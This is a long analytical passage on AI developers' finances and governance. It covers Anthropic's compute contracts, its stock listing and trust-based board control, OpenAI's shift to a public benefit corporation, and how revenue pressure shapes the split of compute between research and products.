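Anthropic's commitments to future payments are a much bigger problem than its past losses. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, and about 86 per cent of its October run rate. It can easily pay this, since it had nearly twice as much in cash even before the listing. But about $382 billion of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 falls in the last three and a quarter years, which raises the average to roughly $117 billion a year.

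In the third quarter, compute cost Anthropic 58 per cent of its revenue. At that ratio, payments of $117 billion a year would require revenue of about $200 billion, three times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic seems to have planned on this basis, since its own projection for 2028, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, goes up to $200 billion.

Suppose instead that revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $7.7 billion that quarter, or $31 billion a year. Together with the committed payments, they would exceed revenue by about $33 billion in the first year and about $80 billion in each later year. The listing raised nearly $120 billion, including the extra shares its bankers bought under an option. Added to the cash from September, that makes about $250 billion, which would last until roughly the middle of 2030.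 This crude calculation leaves out new borrowing and any savings from cancelled contracts or lower costs. It suggests that Anthropic could survive without growth for a few years, but not for the full length of its contracts, some of which run until 2045.

Most of these contracts are hard to leave. The terms below come from Tom's Hardware and cover the largest agreements with amounts stated in the October prospectus.

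| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in rent | after five-year leases | only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
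| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | mostly only if Lambda fails to secure a site or misses deadlines |

In September, Reuters used a confidential draft to count at least $518 billion in Anthropic's contracts with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80 per cent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The November totals are higher, but they use a different basis and include more contracts. The 80 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to them, and the increase doesn't simply mean that Anthropic kept buying.

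Anthropic had good reason to sign such contracts, because demand for its models exceeded its compute and it had to buy extra capacity at short notice. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts and was a main cause of the operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. A developer that orders too little compute has to pay high prices or turn customers away, and in a growing market this happens every month. If it orders too much, it has to pay for machines it can't use profitably, but this problem only appears when growth slows.

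Anthropic's customers can reduce their payments quickly, but the company's largest costs are fixed. Anthropic therefore warns investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and make defaults more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive, or disappear, just when the company needed it. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes to help pay the rent on the chips it leases. The interest rate is 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News. Certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

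These terms give Anthropic a strong reason to keep revenue growing, whatever its managers think about how fast AI should develop. Anthropic could in principle meet the terms by selling a range of narrow products, if customers bought enough of them. But it has bought far more compute than most narrow systems need, and it can use that capacity to serve many kinds of customer with a general model.

### Renting from a rival

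Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is much easier to leave. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its Grok models. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recalls that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". But in May 2026, he agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The companies later added capacity at a second site.

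Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing capacity, which it planned to do in December 2026. That would be $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Total payments could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, but either company can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Infobae calculates in *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) that the agreements could end around late April and late June at the earliest. Neither company had announced a cancellation by mid-November.

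SpaceX has a financial reason to rent to a rival. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* reports that SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about as much each month as that business took in during all of 2025. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX kept some capacity for itself and was training Grok 5 at the second site in May.

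The short notice period protects Anthropic if demand falls, because this is the largest contract it can easily give up. If demand keeps growing, the same clause is a danger, because SpaceX could take the machines back for Grok and leave Anthropic three months to replace them. SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing so. One customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic.

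### Public shareholders

Anthropic listed in November, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, not counting the extra shares and the suppliers' private purchase. It valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

Morningstar's analyst thinks buyers at that price must believe that heavy use of Claude will become lasting revenue, that margins will rise from about 44 to 70 per cent, and that the next generation of compute won't use up all the cash. The investment bank Needham forecast revenue growth of more than 150 per cent in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, valued the shares at about $76, below the offer price, because of data-centre costs and pressure from regulators.

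Because the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, disappointed shareholders cannot remove Anthropic's management, but unlike venture investors they can sell their shares on any trading day. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and had fallen to $81.91 three trading days later, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investors' page. By 2 December they had reached $111.78. Price swings in the first two weeks are too brief to show much about the company or how its managers would respond to a long decline.

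A long decline in Anthropic's share price would make raising money more expensive. If Anthropic misses Broadcom's revenue conditions, holders of the notes may exchange them for shares at 85 per cent of the market price. With the shares at $83, the full $42 billion would convert into about 600 million shares. At half that price, it would convert into about 1.2 billion, or roughly 9 per cent of the shares that existed at the listing. Existing shareholders would therefore lose from both the lower price and the additional new shares.

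Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has questioned whether public markets are too short-term for a company building general-purpose AI, according to City AM's *OpenAI, SpaceX, Anthropic*. The worry is reasonable, but private funders aren't necessarily more patient. Anthropic made most of its long commitments before it listed, and suppliers can demand more through their contracts than shareholders do. A listing may even reduce suppliers' power, since money from selling shares comes without conditions on whose chips to buy.

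### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman then said the company would not list in 2026. Outsiders therefore have no public prospectus to check and must rely on company statements and leaks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026. Later that year, one press report put it at about $70 billion and another at about $50 billion.

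Much of this gap comes from how developers count sales made through cloud partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 in revenue and a $20 cost (gross accounting) or $80 in revenue (net accounting). Its profit is the same either way. Actual shares vary by contract. Accountants normally choose the method based on which company controls the service before the customer receives it.

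The $70 billion figure is presumably gross. It is the better match for Anthropic's run rate of about $81 billion, because Anthropic includes the cloud companies' share in its revenue and then counts it as a sales and marketing expense. Comparing $81 billion with $50 billion would greatly exaggerate Anthropic's lead. The comparison with $70 billion is still approximate, since one figure comes from a prospectus and the other from the press.

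OpenAI expects to split the cost of Stargate, its largest building programme, with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, according to CNA. The $500 billion total is similar to Anthropic's early commitments, but OpenAI's share could be much smaller. Both companies still depend on future revenue to justify the spending. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing had become a concentrated bet on two companies.

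### Parents and founders with another business

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, so their laboratories don't need to show a profit by a certain date. The parent company may be satisfied if general models improve its search engine or advertising, bring customers to its cloud, or stop a rival from taking its users. The laboratory has to persuade only one funder, but if the parent changes its mind, it can reduce the budget, move staff to products or give the chips to another division, and outsiders may never learn of the decision.

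Google also makes money when its competitor Anthropic does well. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic has promised to pay it at least $114.5 billion for computing. If Claude wins business from Gemini, Google loses some sales but recovers part of the money through Anthropic's computing payments and its own shares in the company. This makes it easier for Google to keep funding expensive AI development, because it can benefit even if a competitor does better. But even Google has looked for outside money. Axios reported in June 2026 that the company planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

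A company can fund an AI laboratory from its other businesses only as long as they earn at least as much as the laboratory loses. SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which was less than SpaceX's AI business lost. When that happens, the parent company has to raise money from outside or earn it in some other way, as SpaceX did by renting out its data centres.

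DeepSeek got its early money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A founder who funds a company from another business can decide how long to wait for a return and whether the company needs customers at all. This helps explain how DeepSeek could concentrate on research at first, although Liang's personal interests may matter as much as the source of the money. But this funding is limited, because a hedge fund's profits vary from year to year and are small compared with what the leading American developers now spend.

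### How Chinese developers earn money

Epoch AI found in an October 2026 study that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, each of the six earns about a thirtieth of what each of the two American companies earns. Individual firms differ from these averages, but the gap is too large for the Chinese companies to match American spending from AI sales alone.

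The study identifies five sources of revenue: consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and government bodies, licence fees, and indirect income from cloud services and advertising. Indirect income gives a large technology company a reason to offer a model cheaply, or even release its weights, if this brings in cloud customers or keeps people using its apps. A company that only makes models has no second business like this, so it has to charge enough for the model itself, take on projects for particular clients, or find investors who will cover its losses.

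Contracts with businesses and governments can bring in steady income, but these clients often want the model adapted to their own systems. If every contract needs a lot of this work, the developer has to hire more people as it grows and loses part of the advantage of spreading one model's cost over many uses. A government may also care more about local control or security than about having the best general model.

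The model companies Z.ai and MiniMax were still losing money when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic listed in New York. They had far less revenue than Anthropic had at its listing, so they had to answer to public shareholders at a much earlier stage. This gives them a reason to show sales growth soon, even if a longer research project might eventually be worth more. Alibaba can wait longer for AI sales to grow because its shareholders also own a profitable shopping business.

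## Who controls the developers, and can a legal form hold them to a public purpose?

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, so whoever elects the directors has the final formal say over how the company spends its money. Ordinary shareholders seldom have that power at the leading AI developers. Anthropic's founders and an outside trust choose its board, and a charity chooses OpenAI's. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors have a legal duty to consider the public as well as shareholders.

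### What directors owe

Most large American companies register in Delaware, where directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before deciding and not put their own interests first. Courts rarely overturn an honest and informed decision, so even the directors of an ordinary company can delay a risky AI model by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more in the long run than the delay.

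Directors have much less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the board's advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate.

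Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could more easily have refused Musk's takeover bid.

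Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a listed Delaware company, they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which many investment funds could easily buy. A user harmed by a model, or a worker who lost a job to one, might have another legal claim but could not sue under this duty. Anthropic accepts in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status lets directors weigh public interests without making them directly accountable to the public.

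Shareholders who did sue would probably struggle to win. The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. If Anthropic's directors released a model two months earlier than its safety staff advised, they could argue that losing ground to less careful rivals would be worse for humanity. If they delayed it, they could cite the same public purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

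A company can also give up the status. In Delaware, this usually requires approval from the board and a majority of the voting shares. Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. PBC status therefore protects directors who want to serve the public but does little to make other directors do so.

### Anthropic's shares and board seats

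Anthropic tried to strengthen the duty in 2023 by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and later three. The board now has seven seats.

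The prospectus describes five classes of shares. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N, which normally has no votes. Employees other than the founders get Class E, which has votes on a few matters but no claim on profits.

The other two classes consist of one share each, and neither pays its holder anything. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each member has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can direct it.

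The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options and similar rights, or roughly an eighth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and could do so without losing control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic also can't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes by issuing more shares.

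The trust holds the Class T share, which elects directors but has no vote on general shareholder matters. The names in the table below come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that describes the board on 7 October, shortly before the listing.

| Seats | Director in October 2026 | Who chose the director | Who decides after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
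| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | common shareholders | founders, through Class F |
| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | preferred shareholders (earlier investors) | founders, through Class F |
| 3 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | the trust | the trust |
| 1 | vacant | the trust, until the last director resigned | the trust nominates, a committee approves |

Most accounts say the trust has four seats, and the prospectus says it "generally" has authority to elect a majority. But the trust cannot fill one of those seats, the seventh, on its own. It nominates a candidate, and a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the choice. The founders could therefore block a candidate but not install one of their own. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled his seat five months later.

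The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who elect their own successors. In October it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its managers, even without owning shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he had been too friendly to the company as a trustee.

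Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees' careers support this. They could probably recognise a badly run company but would need advice to judge whether a model was dangerous.

### If the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose the trustees want to hold back a powerful new model and the founders want to release it. The trustees can't order a delay, because the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they also can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace those directors with people who agree.

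They may also hear of the release too late. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that he has seen no explicit requirement for managers to refer decisions like a release to the board.

If the question reaches the board while the seventh seat is empty, the trust can count on at most three votes, and the three directors whom the founders' votes elect could force a tie. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the listing charter kept this rule, Amodei could approve the release. He would probably have a conflict of interest in a vote to dismiss him, but a three–three vote would still not remove him.

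If the seventh seat went to a director sympathetic to the trust, the trust's side would have four votes and could stop the release or replace Amodei. The founders could not use Class F to remove the trust's directors. But according to Mowshowitz, they can overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably through Class E votes. So the trust can win a single dispute if the board is full and the trust's side votes together, but the founders would probably win a long one as long as the staff supported them.

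Outsiders can't work out every step of such a dispute. In October, neither the trust's agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust was public. loops assumes that the trust agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. That power would weaken the trust further.

### If public shareholders disagree with both

Suppose the share price has halved, and public shareholders want new managers or a takeover. They would lose any vote on which the founders were united, because all the Class A shares together carry at most 49.9 per cent of the votes. They also couldn't elect any director on their own, because the trust and the founders between them choose the whole board.

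Public shareholders could gain influence only if the founders disagreed. According to Lichtenberg, when a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shares. If all seven founders vote for or against, they can't tie, but a tie becomes possible once one of them leaves. The first departures could therefore matter a great deal, even if control seems safe while most of the founders remain.

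The right to enforce a public purpose belongs mainly to shareholders, most of whom bought their shares for profit and so have a financial reason to oppose that purpose. Unhappy shareholders can sell or sue, and those who sue might well accuse the directors of giving too much weight to humanity and too little to profit.

### When the founders leave

The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes about 18 months. As long as at least three founders remain, they keep the full 50.1 per cent, even if the others have left. If only three remained, two of them could direct all of it.

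Afterwards, public shareholders would elect the directors the trust doesn't choose, but could not replace them all at once. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats coming up each year. The Class T share has no expiry date. The trust would therefore become the most powerful body in the company when the founders who helped choose its first trustees had left.

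### How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a legal form with no shareholders. It could accept donations but could not offer investors a share of profits, and its leaders concluded that donations would not pay for the compute they wanted.

In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors.

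On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and they did not need the consent of Microsoft, the largest investor. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

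Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The crisis is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model, but much better evidence about what a board needs to replace a popular leader.

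In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The recapitalisation of October 2025 created the PBC but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

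The Foundation received 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value grows enough. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and investors' profits were no longer capped. The Foundation may do better than under the old arrangement if OpenAI becomes only moderately profitable, because it now shares in profits from the start. But it will probably get much less if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the caps were meant for.

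The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal control than Anthropic's trust. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted both terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general. It also agreed that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

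But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, which makes him more independent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee has to step in if it disagrees.

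### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in 2024. He argued that Altman and others had taken his donations for a charity and then used the charity to build a business for private gain. Musk owned a competing AI company, so he stood to benefit from OpenAI's difficulties whether or not his claim had merit.

Musk's lawsuit did not stop the recapitalisation. In May 2026, a California jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to donors. By then, the attorneys general had obtained more for the public by negotiating than Musk did by suing.

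### Founders and parents without a public purpose

Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta but only about an eighth of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 also concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic divides its founders' votes among seven people, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. A founder who controls the votes can change a company's course alone, while an Anthropic founder would have to persuade three of the other six, although people who have worked together for years may often agree anyway.

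Founder control can protect a costly safety measure from impatient shareholders, but it can also protect managers from shareholders who want more caution. Activist shareholders pressed Meta for years to do more about children's safety, and the company resisted. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about the issue, according to The Straits Times.

Investors often accept founder control because founder-controlled companies have done well. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to research by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. This doesn't prove that founder control improves companies, since founders of the most promising companies can demand better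 terms.

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google and then spent years seeking legal independence for it. They wanted a separate structure, similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Google was paying for the research and wanted to use it, and the founders had no votes to compel it. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

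### Do these structures matter?

The best evidence that a legal form can hold a developer to a public purpose is OpenAI's retreat from its 2024 plan. Investors had billions of dollars at stake and little obvious reason to want a charity in charge, but the charity kept control. Aprill thinks the final settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and they could have gone to court. Anthropic has never been a charity, and its status as a public benefit corporation does not by itself give any public official similar power over it.

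DeepMind is an opposite case that supports the same view. Its founders had famous researchers and a good relationship with Google's leaders, but they had no legal right to independence, so they depended on Google's consent.

The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 is some evidence that the real power lies with staff, investors and suppliers. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but most of the company's value was in people who could leave, and Microsoft made their threat to leave credible by offering them jobs. The directors had also explained very little, and one of the four who dismissed him, Ilya Sutskever, soon changed sides. A united board with a clear reason might have kept more of the staff, so the episode doesn't show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive will always fail.

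Anthropic's trustees would have to expect something similar if they acted against Amodei, because the seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and could leave again. The trustees might therefore decide not to act, and outsiders would never see the effect of the founders' informal power.

Anthropic's suppliers can influence the company without votes, because their contracts bind it regardless of who sits on its board. Under new directors, the company would still owe the same payments for compute. It could afford to delay a model for some months, but a pause long enough to shrink the business would be much harder to afford.

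A board can halt one release more easily than it can replace a chief executive. Employees may be angry about a delay, but few are likely to resign over it, and the company can keep selling its existing models. OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic relies more on its founders' intentions. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders can't remove him for keeping that promise, but the trust would need four willing directors to stop him if he broke it.

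## How do customers and revenue change what a developer works on?

Developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to run experiments, so compute used for one is unavailable for the other. They can order more chips, but delivery takes time. In the spring of 2026, the head of a cloud company told The Wall Street Journal that all the power available through the end of the year was already taken, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

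Senior staff, like compute, are scarce. A researcher who spends a month fixing a product can't spend that month testing a new training method. Serving customers can therefore leave less time and compute for research. It can also change which research seems worth doing, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

### A small model of the trade-off

Suppose a developer has one unit of compute and uses a share s to serve customers and the rest, 1 − s, for research. Serving customers earns money now, and p is the weight on that return. Research brings a return later, and r is the weight on that later return after a discount for the delay.

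Both uses have diminishing returns, because the developer starts with its best-paying customers and its most promising experiments. A square root is a simple way to represent this, since four times the compute then gives only twice the return. The developer chooses s to maximise

p√s + r√(1 − s)

At the best split, moving a little compute from one use to the other gains nothing, so p/(2√s) = r/(2√(1 − s)). Rearranging gives

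s/(1 − s) = (p/r)²

If r is twice p, serving gets one unit of compute for every four that go to research, or 20 per cent of the total. If p then doubles, p equals r, and serving and research each get 50 per cent.

This model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p or r, and real returns need not follow a square root. But it helps show that research can get more compute even as its share falls. If the developer's total compute quadruples while research's share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, research gets two and a half times as much compute as before.

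Also, r may depend on p. If a better model lets the developer charge all its customers more, research becomes more valuable whenever serving does. If r were always twice p, serving would get 20 per cent however much customers paid.

### Rewarding what managers can measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a strong reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. An employer who cares about both kinds of task may do better by paying a fixed salary or by giving each kind to different people.

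An AI developer can count users and revenue every day, but it may take years to learn whether an exploratory project was worthwhile. If teams get compute according to their effect on revenue, they have a reason to avoid such projects even if nobody tells them to. A developer can weaken this incentive by giving exploratory research its own staff and a reserved share of compute.

The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the first can increase effort on both.

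### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. In 2025, the split was about even. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's, which Tom's Hardware worked out from the company's prospectus.

| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving | Research share |
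|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | nearly three quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about the same | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion, plus up to $0.12 billion for free use | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion for free use | at least 66% |

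Research's share fell at OpenAI, but spending on it still grew by about 80 per cent. The $9 billion is a projection in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. In the small model, these two splits would mean that p rose from 0.6r to r.

The 2024 figures are approximate. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. The serving figure leaves out what Microsoft presumably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Even if Microsoft spent as much as OpenAI did, which Epoch thinks is probably an overestimate, research would still have made up about 58 per cent of the combined total.

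Anthropic moved the other way, giving research a larger share of its compute in a year when its revenue rose 14-fold. Its spending on serving paying customers only slightly more than doubled in that year. The company earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. In the small model, this is a large rise in p, so r must have risen even more. That is plausible if customers pay mainly for the best model, because a developer that neglects research would then soon lose revenue.

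The compute shortage affected Anthropic's customers. By April 2026 they faced stricter usage limits and more frequent outages, and some businesses had moved to competitors, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool, so it could presumably have moved some from research to customers. It seems to have decided that research was worth more than those sales, though it doesn't disclose how it decides. The research figure also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which may be routine work.

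Neither company's figures show how much research was exploratory. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and basic research. Some of that work was open-ended, but a company also needs many experiments to prepare its next product, so its research budget can grow even while it does less exploratory research.

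### From many products to one priority

OpenAI released many consumer products in 2025, including the video generator Sora, the web browser Atlas and shopping features for ChatGPT. It was also working on a hardware device with the designer Jony Ive. Altman compared this to betting on a series of start-ups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

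Employees told the Journal that managers often moved compute between teams at short notice. OpenAI had also put the Sora team in its research department, although the team had to ship one of the company's best-known products. The Sora app briefly topped Apple's App Store, but then usage stopped growing.

In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because users might leave for Google. He told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health.

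Three months later, OpenAI's main worry was Anthropic. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, called Anthropic's success with businesses a "wake-up call" and told staff in March 2026 that they could not take on "side quests". OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, began deciding which other work to cut.

Simo also wanted to turn ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users into "high-compute users", according to the Financial Express article *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff*. An agent that works on a program for an hour uses far more compute than answering a request for a recipe. If this worked, each user would bring in more money but would also need more chips that could otherwise go to research.

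OpenAI then gave up Sora. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in an April interview with the Associated Press, which WTOP published, that the company had to make sure its next model had enough compute. The closure shows OpenAI choosing its main general model over a separate consumer product. It doesn't prove that research gained, because Friar didn't say whether the compute was needed for training the model or for serving it to users.

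Business customers accounted for about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 40 per cent by April 2026, according to Friar. Perez reported in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* that they provided most of it by November. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the business side had doubled in the third quarter, after a "pretty rough" first half of the year. Business customers' share rose even though consumer revenue also grew.

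Several of the managers who led this change had left by then. Simo left in July, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left soon afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Targets Public Market Debut By 2027 While Dismissing IPO Race Pressure*. OpenAI kept to the strategy without them, which suggests that it came more from the company's situation than from one executive's preferences.

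### Brockman's memo on revenue

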